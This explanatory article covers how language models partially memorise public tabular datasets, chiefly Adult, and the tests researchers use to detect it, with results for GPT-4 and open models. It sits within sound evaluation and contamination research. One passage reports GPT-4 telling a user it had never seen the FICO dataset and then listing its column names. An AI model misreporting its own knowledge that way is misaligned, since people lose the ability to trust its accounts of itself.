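# Partial memorisation of public datasets by language models: why column names and first rows are recalled and later rows are not

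## What does it mean to memorise part of a dataset?

A language model has partially memorised a dataset when it can reproduce some parts word for word but not the rest. It can usually reproduce the column names and the first rows, meaning roughly the first five to ten records. The best-documented case is the Adult income dataset, a table of 1994 US census records that is one of the most popular practice datasets in machine learning. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the opening lines of the Adult file, and the model reproduced the next seven rows exactly. When they gave it consecutive rows from random places in the file and asked for the next row, it got none right in 250 attempts.

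*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026), a paper on generating synthetic records, found that a much newer model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, could also recite the top of the Adult file, from row 2 to row 25. When the model was given only the column names and asked to write its own records, about 70% of them were verbatim copies of rows from the file's first 25.

Researchers care about memorisation because they use public tables to measure how well language models handle data, and a score means less if the answers were in the model's training data. Few researchers check whether they were. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found that none of five papers evaluating language models on public tables had tested whether those tables were in the training data. GPT-4's recitation of seven rows does prove something about its training, but much less than "GPT-4 has memorised Adult" suggests.

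### A table as text

Most public tables circulate as CSV files (the letters stand for comma-separated values). A CSV file is plain text: the top line usually holds the column names, every later line holds one record, and commas separate the values. Cut down to its first five columns, Adult begins like this:

```
Age, WorkClass, fnlwgt, Education, EducationNum
39, State-gov, 77516, Bachelors, 13
50, Self-emp-not-inc, 83311, Bachelors, 13
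38, Private, 215646, HS-grad, 9
```

Barry Becker of the computer company Silicon Graphics extracted the records from the census database, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated them to a public archive in 1996. The original documentation, which survives in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, describes records for 48,842 people, each with six numerical values, eight categorical ones and an income label. A random split put 32,561 of these records in a training file, meant for training small classifiers rather than language models, and 16,281 in a test file. Bordt and colleagues worked with the training file, whose rows are in random order.

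A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a number such as 215646 is usually split into two or more. The model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. This works the same way for tables as for other text. If a table contains a line beginning "39, State-gov, 77516", each repetition of that line in training makes the digits of 77516 more probable after "39, State-gov,". With enough repetitions, the model can produce the whole line unaided.

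Language model developers collect much of their training text from the web, and a CSV file is, as Bordt and colleagues put it, "nothing but a text document" that might be collected too. Bordt and colleagues did not know what GPT-4 was trained on, so they could not check whether its training data included the Adult dataset and had to infer this from the model's output.

That inference is difficult because Adult is online in many versions. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the archive's official page, provides the training records, test records and column descriptions as separate files. OpenML's *Adult-Census-Income* (2023) has the table in a different file format, ARFF. Column names also vary, with "education-num" and "sex" on the official page but "EducationNum" and "Gender" in the copy that Bordt and colleagues used.

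Other pages contain only part of a table. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) points out that textbooks, tutorials and code repositories have reproduced the classic benchmark tables for decades, but a tutorial needs to print only a few rows. Bordt and colleagues, for example, print the first rows of Adult to illustrate a prompt. So a model that has "seen Adult" may have been trained on the entire file, on only its first rows many times over, or on just a page of documentation.

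Reformatting a dataset also affects tests of verbatim recall, because they compare characters and a converted copy holds the same facts in different characters. These tests therefore assume a canonical file, which is one widely copied version with a fixed row order and number format.

### Knowledge, learning and memorisation

Seeing a dataset can affect a model in quite different ways. The most useful classification, from Bordt, Nori and Caruana's *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), separates knowledge about a dataset, learning from it, and memorisation of it. They first presented this paper, which is shorter than the other with the same main title, at a workshop in 2023.

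Knowledge covers facts about the table as a whole, such as who collected it and when, what the columns are called, which values each column allows, and which character separates the values. GPT-4 correctly listed the possible values of Adult's occupation column in an ordinary chat. Given the first column name, both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 supplied the others. Nobody could guess some of these details, such as the occupation "Machine-op-inspct" or the column name "fnlwgt". But the Toronto documentation lists every allowed value of every categorical column and contains no records, so a model could acquire this kind of knowledge without seeing any of the data. The column names that GPT-4 gave matched the spelling in the researchers' own copy and not the official one, which suggests that they came from some other page, and any page listing those names would have been enough.

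Learning means picking up the statistical relations between columns well enough to perform tasks that depend on them. In the Adult dataset, "Bachelors" in the education column goes with 13 in the next column, the education number, and "HS-grad" goes with 9. Bordt and colleagues gave the models the beginning of a record and asked for the next value. The models predicted the education number significantly better than random draws from that column would have. A model that writes 13 after "Bachelors" has learned a rule that applies equally well to people who are not in the dataset.

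Learning can look a lot like memorisation. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write its own Adult records, giving it only the dataset's name, the column names and some examples from other tables. On average, each record matched the closest real one in 13.3 of 15 values. Real rows are almost as similar to each other, matching their closest neighbour in 12.7 of 15 values on average, so the high overlap does not by itself show copying. None of GPT-3.5's records was an exact copy, and the column that repeatedly failed to match was fnlwgt.

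Memorisation, in this scheme, means knowing more about particular records than could be inferred from the true distribution, which is the whole pattern of the population the records came from. A statistician who understood that population perfectly but had never opened the file could estimate quite well the income of a 28-year-old Cuban-born woman with a bachelor's degree and a private-sector job, but could not say that her fnlwgt value is 338409. A model can, as one of the researchers' examples shows. The prompt breaks off in the middle of a word in Adult's third record, and the model finishes the word, completes the record and continues through the fourth and fifth, with that number in its place.

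This definition applies to each record separately, so a model can memorise part of a dataset. Adult has one set of column names and one overall pattern of relations between its columns, but it has 32,561 rows, and a model may be able to reproduce only ten of them. Copied records can also appear alongside others in the same batch of output. When GPT-4 generated Adult records, 11.4% were exact copies of real ones, and Bordt and colleagues found that these were largely the first ten rows of the file, repeated. The rest drew on what the model had learned about the columns.

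### Why unpredictable values are evidence

The case for memorisation rests entirely on values that nobody could work out without seeing the data. Bordt and colleagues reason that a table contains the outcomes of random variables, and that a model cannot consistently reproduce random outcomes it has never seen.

Adult suits this reasoning unusually well because of its fnlwgt ("final weight") column. This survey weight is roughly the number of people in the US population whom a respondent represents. According to Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, another online copy of the table, the Census Bureau ties these weights to independent estimates of the civilian population. The weights are largely uncorrelated with the other columns, so a person's age, job and schooling are almost no help in guessing the number. The column also has roughly 21,600 distinct weights, equal to 66.48% of the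 number of rows.

Luck is not a serious explanation for GPT-4's seven exact rows, each of which included the correct weight. If guesses are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of *k* correct guesses in a row is *p*^*k*. Suppose someone has the complete list of Adult's weights, does not know which belongs to whom, and picks one at random each time. Then *p* is about 1 in 21,600, and the probability of seven correct weights in a row is about 5 × 10⁻³¹. Someone who had not seen the data would be much less likely to succeed.

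The income label in Adult has two options, and according to the documentation, 76.07% of the people earn $50,000 or less. Someone who has never seen the file and always gives that answer will label seven random rows all correctly about 15% of the time, and will get around 190 out of 250 right. A correct label is therefore almost no evidence that a model has seen the file. The same holds for any column with few options or one dominant value, and for any value that can be inferred from its neighbours, as 13 can from "Bachelors".

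Row order can also make values predictable, because in a sorted file the preceding rows reveal much of the next one. When *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) screened out continuations that were predictable from repeated values and record order, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on one hospital dataset fell from 47% to 2.1%. Adult's rows are in random order, so ten consecutive rows contain no clue to the eleventh beyond the table's general statistics. A model that produced the eleventh exactly would have to be drawing on a copy it had seen before.

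Exact reproduction of part of a dataset is evidence that the model was trained on that part, but not that it was trained on the rest. The seven rows GPT-4 reproduced show that its training data contained those rows, probably many times. The training data may also have contained the other 32,000 or so rows, or the seven may have come only from a tutorial that printed the top of the table.

### Two words that cause trouble

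Contamination means that a model's training data included evaluation data. Researchers disagree about its scope. Bordt and colleagues count knowledge, learning and memorisation as types of contamination. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) separate contamination from memorisation, and they find contamination on the Adult dataset even in models that could not complete a single random row.

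"Header" also has two meanings. It usually means the top line of a table, which contains the column names, and *Cleaning or Recalling?* uses it this way when it describes a prompt made of a header and ten consecutive rows. In the header test, the standard check for recall of a file's opening, the prompt contains the column names and some of the first rows, and the model has to continue with the rows that follow. A pass is evidence that the model recalls the first rows, but not that it recalls the column names, which it could read in the prompt.

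Published work has already confused knowledge with memorisation. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) describes the header test as one in which the model reconstructs "the header (column names)" and the first few rows. It then treats the field names that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, produced for a heart-disease table, such as "RestingECG", as a sign of memorisation. By the definitions above, correct field names count as knowledge. The paper calls the rows that GPT-4o wrote beneath them "realistic", which is a weaker claim than calling them exact.

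## How is recall of column names, first rows and random rows tested?

Bordt and colleagues test each kind of recall with a separate prompt. Their column-names test measures knowledge of a dataset, and four other tests measure memorisation. All five require only sending a model text and reading its reply, so they also work on models such as GPT-4, whose training data and internal probabilities are secret.

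| Test | What the prompt contains | What counts as correct | What a pass is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column names | The dataset's name and first column name | The remaining names, as the file writes them | Knowledge of the table's layout |
| Header | The start of the file, up to a point in its first eight lines | At least the next row, exactly | Recall of the first rows |
| Row completion | Consecutive rows from a random position | The whole next row, exactly | Recall of random rows |
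| Feature completion | A random row without one nearly unique value | That value, exactly | Recall of random rows, in any order |
| First token | The same as for row completion | The first token of the next row, more often than a baseline | Recall of random rows |

### Column names

For the Adult dataset, the column-names prompt gives the name "adult" and the column name "Age", and the model has to supply the remaining names, starting with "WorkClass" and "fnlwgt". Bordt and colleagues found the replies easy to judge because they either listed the names in the file's own format or were clearly invented.

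Passing the column-name test is not evidence that a model has memorised any rows. For example, people can download FICO, a table of credit records, only after signing a data usage agreement, yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both supply its column names, including "NumTrades60Ever2DerogPubRec". That name is too specific to guess easily, but a model could have learned it from a paper or code.

### The header test

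The researchers cut the canonical file at a random point in each of rows 2, 4, 6 and 8, and use everything before each cut as a prompt. Row 1 seems to be the column names, because the published example on Adult stops in the third record, which is on the fourth line of the file. If so, the shortest prompt contains the column names and part of the first record, and the longest contains the column names, six complete records and part of the seventh. The model continues all four prompts, and passes if its best continuation contains at least the next row, word for word.

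The full prompt for Adult has three parts. It opens with an instruction that the model is an autocomplete bot for tabular datasets and should complete the data. Two worked examples follow. One shows the top of Iris, a table of flower measurements, stopping at "Iris-s", and then the correct continuation, which starts with "etosa". The other does the same with California Housing, a table of house prices, and stops in the middle of a number. Last comes the top of Adult, here with most columns left out:

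```
Age, WorkClass, fnlwgt, ..., Income
39, State-gov, 77516, ..., <=50K
50, Self-emp-not-inc, 83311, ..., <=50K
38, Private, 215646, ..., Handlers-cleane
```

The model's continuation starts in the middle of the word:

```
rs, Not-in-family, ..., <=50K
53, Private, 234721, ..., <=50K
28, Private, 338409, ..., <=50K
37, Private, 284582, ..., <=50K
```

Completing the third record is weak evidence of memorisation here, because the prompt already contains the record's weight, only one ending fits "Handlers-cleane", and most of the remaining values are common. The first strong evidence would be correctly completing the next record, where the model has to produce the weight 234721 itself.

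Keeping the best of four continuations prevents one awkward cut from failing a model that does know the rows, and it raises the probability of a lucky pass at most fourfold. If a guesser who knows the list of weights has a 1 in 21,600 chance of picking the right one, four attempts raise that to at most 1 in 5,400. Bordt and colleagues found no borderline cases anyway, since a model either continued for many rows or failed to complete even one.

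The test cannot measure how much of the file a model has memorised, because one correct row is enough to pass. A model could pass whether it had memorised only the fourth record of Adult or all 32,561. One row is 0.003% of the file, and GPT-4's seven rows are 0.02%. Repeating the test would not help, since every prompt starts at the top of the file. A longer continuation would help only if it ran to the end, as when GPT-4 reproduced all of Iris from its first few rows. That is feasible for Iris, which has 150 rows, but hardly for Adult.

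### Tests on random rows

The row completion test checks whether a model can recall rows from the rest of the file. The model receives a block of consecutive rows from a random position and must produce the next one. The example in Bordt and colleagues' workshop paper uses the Titanic passenger list, with 15 rows in each block. The prompt includes neither the dataset's name nor its column names.

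The same template works for Adult. Suppose the random position is at the very end of the file. Using the records in Hugging Face's copy, the block would look like this, again with most columns left out:

```
39, Local-gov, 111499, ..., >50K
37, Private, 198216, ..., <=50K
(11 more rows)
58, Private, 151910, ..., <=50K
22, Private, 201490, ..., <=50K
```

The correct answer is the last record in the file, which begins "52, Self-emp-inc, 287927" and has 12 more values. The model must get all 15 values right. Nothing in the block points to 287927, or to the unusual capital gain of 15024 later in the record.

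Every target row needs 15 rows before it, so the target can never be one of the first 15. A model that has memorised only the top of the file therefore has no advantage in this test. In a file as long as Adult, leaving out 15 rows makes almost no difference to the sample. The fraction of rows that a model completes over many random positions estimates how much of the file it can recite, which the header test cannot do. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of positions.

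The feature completion test uses one row at a time. The prompt lists all the row's values as pairs, such as "Age = 28, WorkClass = Federal-gov", except one, which the model must supply. The missing value must come from a column whose values rarely repeat. Bordt and colleagues used the weight for Adult, the passenger's name for Titanic, and a risk score with three decimal places for OpenML Diabetes, a table of medical measurements. They did not run the test on Iris because it has no suitable column. The prompt doesn't include neighbouring rows, so the test should also work if the model learned the records from a shuffled copy of the file.

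The first token test uses the same prompts as the row completion test but scores only the first token of the answer, which for Adult is the start of a person's age. A model can sometimes guess this token correctly, so the test compares its accuracy with a baseline. When the rows are in random order, a model that has never seen the data cannot do better in the long run than always giving the most common first token. On Adult, that strategy is right about 26% of the time. In 250 attempts it would get 65 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A model would therefore need roughly 77 correct answers to beat it at the usual 5% significance level, and GPT-4 had 68.

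For files whose rows are not in random order, the researchers train two statistical models, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, to predict the first token from the preceding rows, and take the best result as the baseline. The baseline reaches 95% on California Housing and Wine (a small table of chemical measurements), so the researchers skip the test on these datasets because a language model could hardly do better.

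### Why the prompts contain examples from other datasets

A base model, trained only to predict the next token, will usually continue the text it receives. PyPI's *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Data*, the download page for the researchers' software, gives an example in which Meta's Llama-2-70b receives the top of Iris without any instruction and continues with the correct rows. Chat models are further trained to answer requests, so one might respond to a fragment of a table by describing it. Worked examples show the model that it should continue the text.

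Bordt and colleagues take the examples in their prompts from datasets other than the one under test, because examples from the same dataset would give away some of the information being tested for. They prefer datasets that they know the model has seen, and call the method zero-knowledge prompting. The standard examples come from Iris, Adult, Titanic, Wine and California Housing, with OpenML Diabetes replacing any of the five that is under test. The examples can change the result: in an ordinary chat, GPT-4 replied that it did not know FICO's column names because it had never seen the dataset, but it listed them when the prompt included examples from other datasets.

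The researchers use this method for the column-names and header tests, and when they ask a model to generate its own records. Their published prompts for row completion and feature completion instead take the examples from the same file. The feature completion prompt for Adult shows five other Adult records with their weights before asking for the weight in a sixth. The examples teach the model the format and typical size of a weight, but it can't work out the sixth person's weight from the other five. Because only exact matches count, the examples are fairly harmless as long as the missing value is unpredictable.

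### Temperature and near misses

Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of tokens. Bordt and colleagues run all their memorisation tests at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 95% at each of the 40 steps in a row. At temperature 0, the model reproduces the row every time. If it drew each token according to its probability, it would reproduce the row only 0.95^40 of the time, or about 13%. A test at a higher temperature could therefore miss a row that the model has memorised.

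The software also shows the Levenshtein distance between each wrong answer and the correct one. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. If the correct weight is 287927, the answers 287921 and 28792 are both at distance 1. Matching characters appear in green, wrong ones in red and missing digits in violet. Only answers at distance 0 count as correct. Partial credit would be misleading on Adult, where an invented record can easily agree with a real one on "Private", "White", "United-States" and "<=50K".

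Answers that are close but not exact can still be informative if there is a baseline to compare them with. For files in random order, Bordt and colleagues propose checking whether the model's answers are closer to the actual next rows than to randomly chosen ones. A model with no memory of the file should show no difference.

In one feature completion run on Adult that Bordt and colleagues printed, GPT-4's wrong answers included the weights 209642 and 234721, twice each. These are the weights of the eighth and fourth records in the file, so the model seems to have recited numbers from the first rows when asked about random ones.

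### What tabmemcheck automates

The researchers published their tests as tabmemcheck, an open-source Python package. The user supplies a CSV file and access to a model, and the package chooses the positions, builds and sends the prompts, counts the exact matches and colours the differences. One command runs all the tests and prints a short report. The package supports OpenAI's models directly, and users can connect others with a few lines of code.

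The package also helps users choose a baseline. It can check whether a file's rows are independent by trying to predict a column from the preceding rows. If the predictions are more accurate than always guessing the column's average, the rows are not independent, and the most common first token is too weak a baseline.

Users have to interpret the scores themselves. InterpretML's *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Datasets*, the guide to newer versions of the package, discusses whether 3 correct rows out of 25 mean that a model has memorised the dataset, which its developers are often asked. There is no general answer, because it depends on how unpredictable the rows are. Three exact rows of OpenML Diabetes would be fairly strong evidence, because its medical measurements are varied, but three rows of Iris would not, because many of its flowers are nearly identical. For this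 reason, Bordt and colleagues judged the results in their own paper by hand.

### Why a pass means more than a failure

Bordt and colleagues assess their tests by significance and power. A test is highly significant if a model that has not memorised the data would almost never pass, and it has high power if a model that has memorised the data would usually pass. They consider all four memorisation tests highly significant, so they treat a pass as definitive evidence that the model has memorised something, though not necessarily the entire dataset. They think little can be known about the tests' power, because a model may have memorised a table that no prompt has yet extracted.

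A pass is convincing even if the test has low power, but nobody can interpret a failure properly without knowing the power. If *a* is the probability of a pass without memorisation and *b* is the power, a pass multiplies the odds that the model has memorised the rows by *b*/*a*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). For example, if the odds are even before the test, *a* is 0.001 and the power is only 10%, a pass raises the probability of memorisation from 50% to 99%, while a failure lowers it only to 47%. With a power of 90%, a failure would lower it to 9%.

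The argument depends on *a* being tiny, which is true for a row of Adult that includes its weight but not for a row that has many duplicates in the file. Silvestri and colleagues object that the tests have no criterion for when memorisation implies contamination. They cite Iris, where one model completed 182 of 250 rows and another completed 5. The objection is fair for low scores like the 5, which could result from prediction or slight memorisation. It is weaker for tables with truly random values.

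A model's failure on one test is somewhat easier to interpret if it passes another test on the same file. GPT-4 passes the header test on the Adult dataset, so its failures on random rows can't be explained by problems such as a refusal to recite tables or trouble with the file's format. It could still fail on random rows because it is easier to start reciting from the top of a file.

### Other ways to test

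Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen (2025), in *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data*, changed several of these procedures to test 15 models automatically. They wrote each record as a sentence, by default in the form "The Age is 39, The WorkClass is State-gov", whereas Bordt and colleagues used the raw lines of the file for the header and row completion tests.

In their closest equivalent to the header test, the model receives the dataset's name, its column names and the first four records, and has to produce the fifth. The test uses one cut instead of four, always between two records, so a pass is evidence only about the fifth record.

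For random rows, they show the model four complete records and a fifth without its last three values, all drawn at random from the file. The model therefore can't use row order, but the result depends on which columns come last. In Adult, those are weekly hours, country and income. Of the last 61 records in Hugging Face's copy, 19 end in 40 hours, United-States and <=50K, so a model that always gave this answer would be right on almost a third of them. Their feature completion test can have the same weakness because it does not require a column with nearly unique values. They acknowledge that Adult's income column, with two possible values, is easier to complete than education, with 16.

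Ronval and colleagues also score replies differently. They check by program whether every missing value appears somewhere in the reply, and they limit the reply's length to reduce accidental matches. They report that GPT-4 failed more completion tests than in the earlier work. Bordt and colleagues also count only exact matches and use Levenshtein distance for display, so Ronval and colleagues are mistaken when they suggest that the earlier work's reliance on that distance explains the gap. The sentence format is a more likely cause, because it looks nothing like the text of the original file. Ronval and colleagues tried four formats and found little or no difference, but all four put the column name next to each value, so they did not test plain CSV.

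In two of the tests by Ronval and colleagues, the model has to recognise data instead of reciting it. In one, it sees four random records, written as sentences, and has to name the dataset. Ronval and colleagues count this as a memorisation test, but the sentences contain the column names, so a model that has only read the documentation could recognise the Adult dataset from the column name "fnlwgt". The tabmemcheck package has a similar test that uses a file's first rows, and InterpretML lists that test separately from those for verbatim memorisation.

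In the other recognition test, the model judges whether a record is original or altered. The researchers alter a record by replacing one value with a value from the same column of another record. The prompt shows one original and its altered version as examples, and the model then classifies 100 records, half of them altered. Guessing gives 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a single score between 40% and 60% is no evidence of recognition. Google's Gemini 1.5 had the highest average across their nine datasets, at 70%.

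This test could detect memories that are too weak for a model to recite, but a model can also score well without memorisation. If the swap puts an education number of 9 next to "Bachelors", a model that has learned how the two columns relate can spot the mistake without having seen the record. If the swap changes only the weight, the record still looks plausible, so the model has to remember the original number. Ronval and colleagues report one score for all swaps, which mixes learning with memorisation.

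## Which datasets are recalled only at the start, and which throughout?

In 2023 and 2024, Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven popular public datasets. Both models could reproduce the first rows of all seven. GPT-4 could also complete many randomly chosen rows from Titanic, Iris, Wine and OpenML Diabetes. Neither model completed any randomly chosen rows from Adult, California Housing or the diabetes dataset included with the scikit-learn programming library.

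### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The table shows how many answers on random rows were correct, out of the number of attempts. "Next row" is the row completion test, and "missing value" is the feature completion test. Both models passed the header test on every dataset listed.

| Dataset | Next row, GPT-3.5 | Next row, GPT-4 | Value removed | Missing value, GPT-3.5 | Missing value, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
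| Titanic | 194/250 | 222/250 | Passenger's name | 238/250 | 236/250 |
| Iris | 35/136 | 125/136 | None suitable | – | – |
| Wine | 16/164 | 84/164 | Malic acid | 77/178 | 131/178 |
| OpenML Diabetes | 18/250 | 79/250 | Risk score | 237/250 | 243/250 |
| Adult | 0/250 | 0/250 | Weight | 0/250 | 0/250 |
| California Housing | 0/250 | 0/250 | Median income | 0/250 | 1/250 |
| scikit-learn diabetes | 0/250 | 0/250 | Column S2 | 1/250 | 1/250 |

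Bordt and colleagues seem to have tested every possible position in Iris and Wine. Their 136 attempts on Iris and 164 on Wine are exactly the numbers of lines in the two files that have at least 15 lines above them, if the column names count as a line. If so, GPT-4's 125 correct rows come from a test of nearly the whole of Iris rather than a sample.

On OpenML Diabetes, GPT-4 supplied 97% of the missing risk scores but only 32% of the next rows. This is probably because the prompt for feature completion includes the rest of a patient's record, which is enough to identify the patient, while row completion depends on which patient comes next in the file. GPT-4 seems to have memorised nearly all the records but not their order. In Titanic, every row starts with a passenger number and the numbers run in sequence, so the previous rows show which passenger comes next. GPT-4 supplied 89% of the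 next rows and 94% of the missing names on that dataset.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that both models have "essentially memorized the entire datasets" listed in the top four lines of the table. That fits GPT-4 on Titanic and Iris but is too strong for GPT-3.5 on Wine, where it completed 10% of the rows and 43% of the malic acid values. Their own summary marks GPT-3.5's row completion as ambiguous on Iris, Wine and OpenML Diabetes. Five of the eight non-zero row scores in the table lie between 7% and 51%, although the researchers describe the scores as either close to zero or fairly large. So a model can partially memorise a dataset in at least two ways. GPT-4 recalled the top of Adult and nothing else that the tests could find, but it recalled about half of Wine, in rows from throughout the file.

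The scikit-learn table appears only in the 2023 workshop paper and holds different data from OpenML Diabetes, despite the similar name. Both models recalled its column names and passed the header test, but on the first token of random rows GPT-3.5 scored 26% and GPT-4 22%, while a simple statistical method scored 40%. Bordt and colleagues note that another version of this data is online. A model that had memorised random rows of that version would fail here, so the zeros are somewhat weaker evidence than those on Adult.

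Most of these results come from model versions that OpenAI released between March and June 2023. Bordt and colleagues repeated the memorisation tests on a GPT-4 version from January 2024, whose training data ran to December 2023 instead of 2021, and got the same results. The two extra years of web text had not visibly extended GPT-4's recall of Adult or California Housing. The workshop paper and the longer paper give identical counts for every dataset they share, so they report the same measurements and don't independently confirm each other.

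### Datasets the models should not know

A pass on the header test would mean little if models could also pass it on data they had never seen. To check this, Bordt and colleagues ran the same tests on datasets that were probably not in the training data:

- Spaceship Titanic, an artificial dataset about a fictional event, which the competition site Kaggle released in 2022.
- ACS Income and ACS Travel, which the researchers built from the 2022 American Community Survey.
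- ICU, a table of 102 hospital patients that they put together themselves.
- FICO, which people can download only after signing an agreement.
- Pneumonia, a medical dataset that its owners have never released. Only the workshop paper includes it.

Neither model passed the header test on any of these datasets. On random rows, the two models together completed none in 950 attempts on the datasets other than FICO, and 3 in 500 attempts on FICO. About 5.6% of FICO's rows are duplicates, many of which consist only of the number −9 repeated, and one of the 3 correct completions was a row of this kind.

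ACS Income is the most useful comparison, because its designers meant it to resemble Adult. Both tables describe Americans' age, schooling, work and income. When GPT-4 saw the top of ACS Income, it wrote eight more records but did not reproduce even the next row of the file. So the ability to invent plausible census records does not explain how GPT-4 continued Adult.

Feature completion scores on these datasets depend partly on how easy the removed column is to guess. In ACS Income, the researchers removed each person's occupation, and both models got 2 out of 25 right (8%). Both scored 0% on Adult, although they had certainly seen its first rows. The missing values there were survey weights, which are harder to guess than occupations. GPT-4's 14 correct answers out of 250 on FICO are also weak evidence of memorisation, because the missing value was the number of months since a person's oldest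 account opened, and many records can share the same number.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. The models had only 25 attempts each at row completion on ICU and the two ACS datasets. The ICU table was new, but the researchers derived it from data that had been in a public Harvard archive since 2018, so the models may already have seen the underlying records. Bordt and colleagues suggest that the registration requirement may have kept the FICO file out of the training data. They add that the models may have seen the file without memorising it, or that the tests may have failed to detect memorisation.

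Newer models can also recall details of a dataset that older ones could not. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 could give Spaceship Titanic's column names and the values its columns allow, although it still failed the memorisation tests.

### Open models

Bordt and colleagues also ran the header and row completion tests on five models that anyone can download: OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Gemma 2 from Google, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta, and Qwen1.5 from Alibaba. The size in each model's name is in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The table shows which parts of each dataset the researchers judged each model to have memorised.

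| Model | Titanic | Adult | OpenML Diabetes | Wine | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | First rows unclear | Neither | Neither | Neither | Random rows; first rows unclear |
| Gemma 2 27B | First and random rows | First rows | First rows | First rows | First and random rows |
| Llama 3 70B | First rows | First rows | First rows | First rows | First and random rows |
| Qwen1.5 72B | First rows | First rows | First rows | Neither | First and random rows |
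| Llama 3.1 405B | First rows; random rows unclear | First rows | First rows | First rows | First and random rows |

The models usually recalled only the first rows. Excluding Iris, they passed the header test in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and in 13 of those 15 they clearly failed on random rows. The two exceptions were both on Titanic, where Gemma 2 passed on random rows and Llama 3.1 gave an ambiguous result.

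These results show that the answer for several datasets depends on the model. GPT-4 reproduced almost nine in ten random rows of Titanic, but Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 reproduced only the top of the file. GPT-4 could fill in nearly any missing risk score in OpenML Diabetes, but none of the open models passed row completion on it. Saying that "language models have memorised" one of these datasets is therefore misleading unless the model is named. Adult is the most consistent of the five, because every model that could recite any of it could recite only the first rows.

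Iris is the main exception in the other direction, since all five models passed on random rows. They may have done so partly by predicting values rather than recalling them, because so many of the flowers are nearly identical. OLMo's result is consistent with this, because it passed on random rows without clearly passing on the first rows, which a model that had memorised the file should reproduce at least as well.

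The comparison also included FICO and Spaceship Titanic. No model passed either test on them, but Llama 3.1's header test result on Spaceship Titanic was ambiguous. That dataset had been public for about two years when Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so the model's training data could have included it.

Tests on a wider range of datasets give a similar but less detailed picture. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) reports the results of tabmemcheck tests on 13 public datasets, with 25 random positions for each test. At least one model showed knowledge of each of seven datasets (54%), and at least one showed partial memorisation of each of eight (62%). So at least one dataset was partly memorised even though no model could list its column names, which is the reverse of the usual order. We cannot tell from the 62% figure how many of the eight were recalled only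 at the start.

### Copied records that look like wide recall

Counting exact copies among the records a model generates can make its recall look wider than it is. In their workshop paper, Bordt and colleagues drew 1,000 records per dataset. Copies made up 11.4% of GPT-4's records for Adult and 10.4% for California Housing, but in both cases they came largely from the file's first ten rows.

Ten rows are only 0.03% of the Adult file, so the percentages above are not the share of each file that GPT-4 had memorised. About a tenth of Adult would be some 3,700 rows.

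The percentage of copies measures how often a model reproduces memorised data, so it can be high even when the model has memorised very little.

The percentage of copied records can also understate memorisation. GPT-3.5 passed the header test on Adult, so it had memorised the first rows, but none of the 1,000 records it generated was an exact copy. On OpenML Diabetes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 copied at almost the same rate (52.7% and 53.3%), although GPT-4 completed more than four times as many random rows.

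Anyone who uses generated records as evidence should therefore note the position of every copied row and count the distinct rows. GPT-4's copies, about 114, came from the top ten rows of the Adult file, so they add nothing to the result of the header test. The same number of distinct rows from throughout the file would have been strong evidence of wide recall.

GPT-3.5 seems to have retained real survey weights from Adult, but not which records they belong to. None of the records it wrote was an exact copy, yet 99.74% of their individual values occur somewhere in the correct column of the file. Each record has 15 values, so on average it contains about 0.04 values (15 × 0.26%) that do not occur there. Even if all of those were survey weights, at least 96% of the weights it wrote would be real. An invented six-digit number would match far less often.

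The model could have reached the same percentage by repeating a few dozen weights many times, so it had not necessarily memorised thousands of them. Even so, the result means that "only the first rows" describes the records the models could reproduce in full, and they may have retained more of the file.

### Results across fifteen models

Ronval and colleagues tested a larger group of models, including three from OpenAI, two versions of Google's Gemini and ten open models with between 2.7 and 11 billion parameters. Six of their nine datasets also appear in the work of Bordt and colleagues. The three new ones are Bank Marketing, German Credit and a table of thyroid cancer patients that was published after all the models had been trained.

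In both studies, most of the models knew a good deal about the popular datasets, such as their column names, but did much worse on the completion tests, which require actual records. Titanic was the exception in both. Ronval and colleagues suggest that models recall it better because it is famous and because each passenger number belongs to a single record. None of the 15 models knew the thyroid data, which is some evidence that the knowledge tests do not produce many false positives.

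Apart from GPT-4's extra failures on the completion tests, the studies appear to disagree mainly about Spaceship Titanic. Ronval and colleagues found signs that the January 2024 version of GPT-4 had learned the dataset. Because the earlier result was negative, they took this as a hint that GPT-4's contamination was still growing. Bordt and colleagues report in an appendix that the same version had learned the dataset's column names and values, so the two studies agree about that version.

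Ronval and colleagues give each model a contamination score from 0 to 1, which appears to be the share of positive results among 81, from nine tests on each of nine datasets. Gemini 1.0 had the highest score, at 0.60, followed by GPT-4o at 0.59, Gemini 1.5 at 0.58, GPT-4 at 0.57 and GPT-3.5 at 0.53. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 tied for the highest score among the open models, at 0.51, and T0, an older model, had the lowest score overall, at 0.01.

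These scores are weak evidence of how well models recall rows, because only three of the nine tests require a model to reproduce values from a particular record. The other six cover column names, the values a column can take, or the name of a dataset. A model that had only read good documentation could therefore score 6/9, or 0.67, without recalling any records, and no model scored that high.

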